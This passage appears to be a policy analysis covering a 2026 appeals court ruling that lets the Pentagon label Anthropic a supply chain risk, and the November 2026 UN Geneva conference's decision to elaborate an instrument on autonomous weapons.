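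The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on 25 September, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the designation depends on a supplier's actions, whatever its motives.

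The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Neither ruling depended on whether current AI is fit to select and attack targets, the question on which Anthropic had based its refusal.

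### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has separate protocols restricting arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons.

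They had some reason for optimism. On 4 September an expert group had agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, including a definition of the weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The group left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that negotiations begin.

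Those who want a treaty argue that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an attacker must legally distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, all of which are hard to do when nobody has seen the target. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups add that armies will be reluctant to give these weapons up once they depend on them. The groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

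Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of making the future rules binding, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, which is true but not a full answer. Air defence is the best support for their position. A treaty that required a person to approve each shot would outlaw a Patriot battery's automatic mode, the only practical defence against some missile attacks. The campaigners' proposal would instead regulate such systems and ban others, chiefly weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control.

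The conference takes decisions by consensus, so one state can block any text. In the early hours of 21 November the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, a compromise that ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes as softened. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains.

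Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty is still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called in October for negotiations on an instrument. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both the praise and the criticism are fair, because the states now have a deadline for writing rules, but any one of them can still refuse to be bound in 2028.

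The drafters will have to define lethal autonomous weapons carefully. These are usually understood as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Rules based on that definition would cover an interceptor that fires automatically at an incoming rocket, but may not cover a bombing that an officer approves after 20 seconds. An army could then avoid the rules by adding a person who presses "approve", as a bank might try to do to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.
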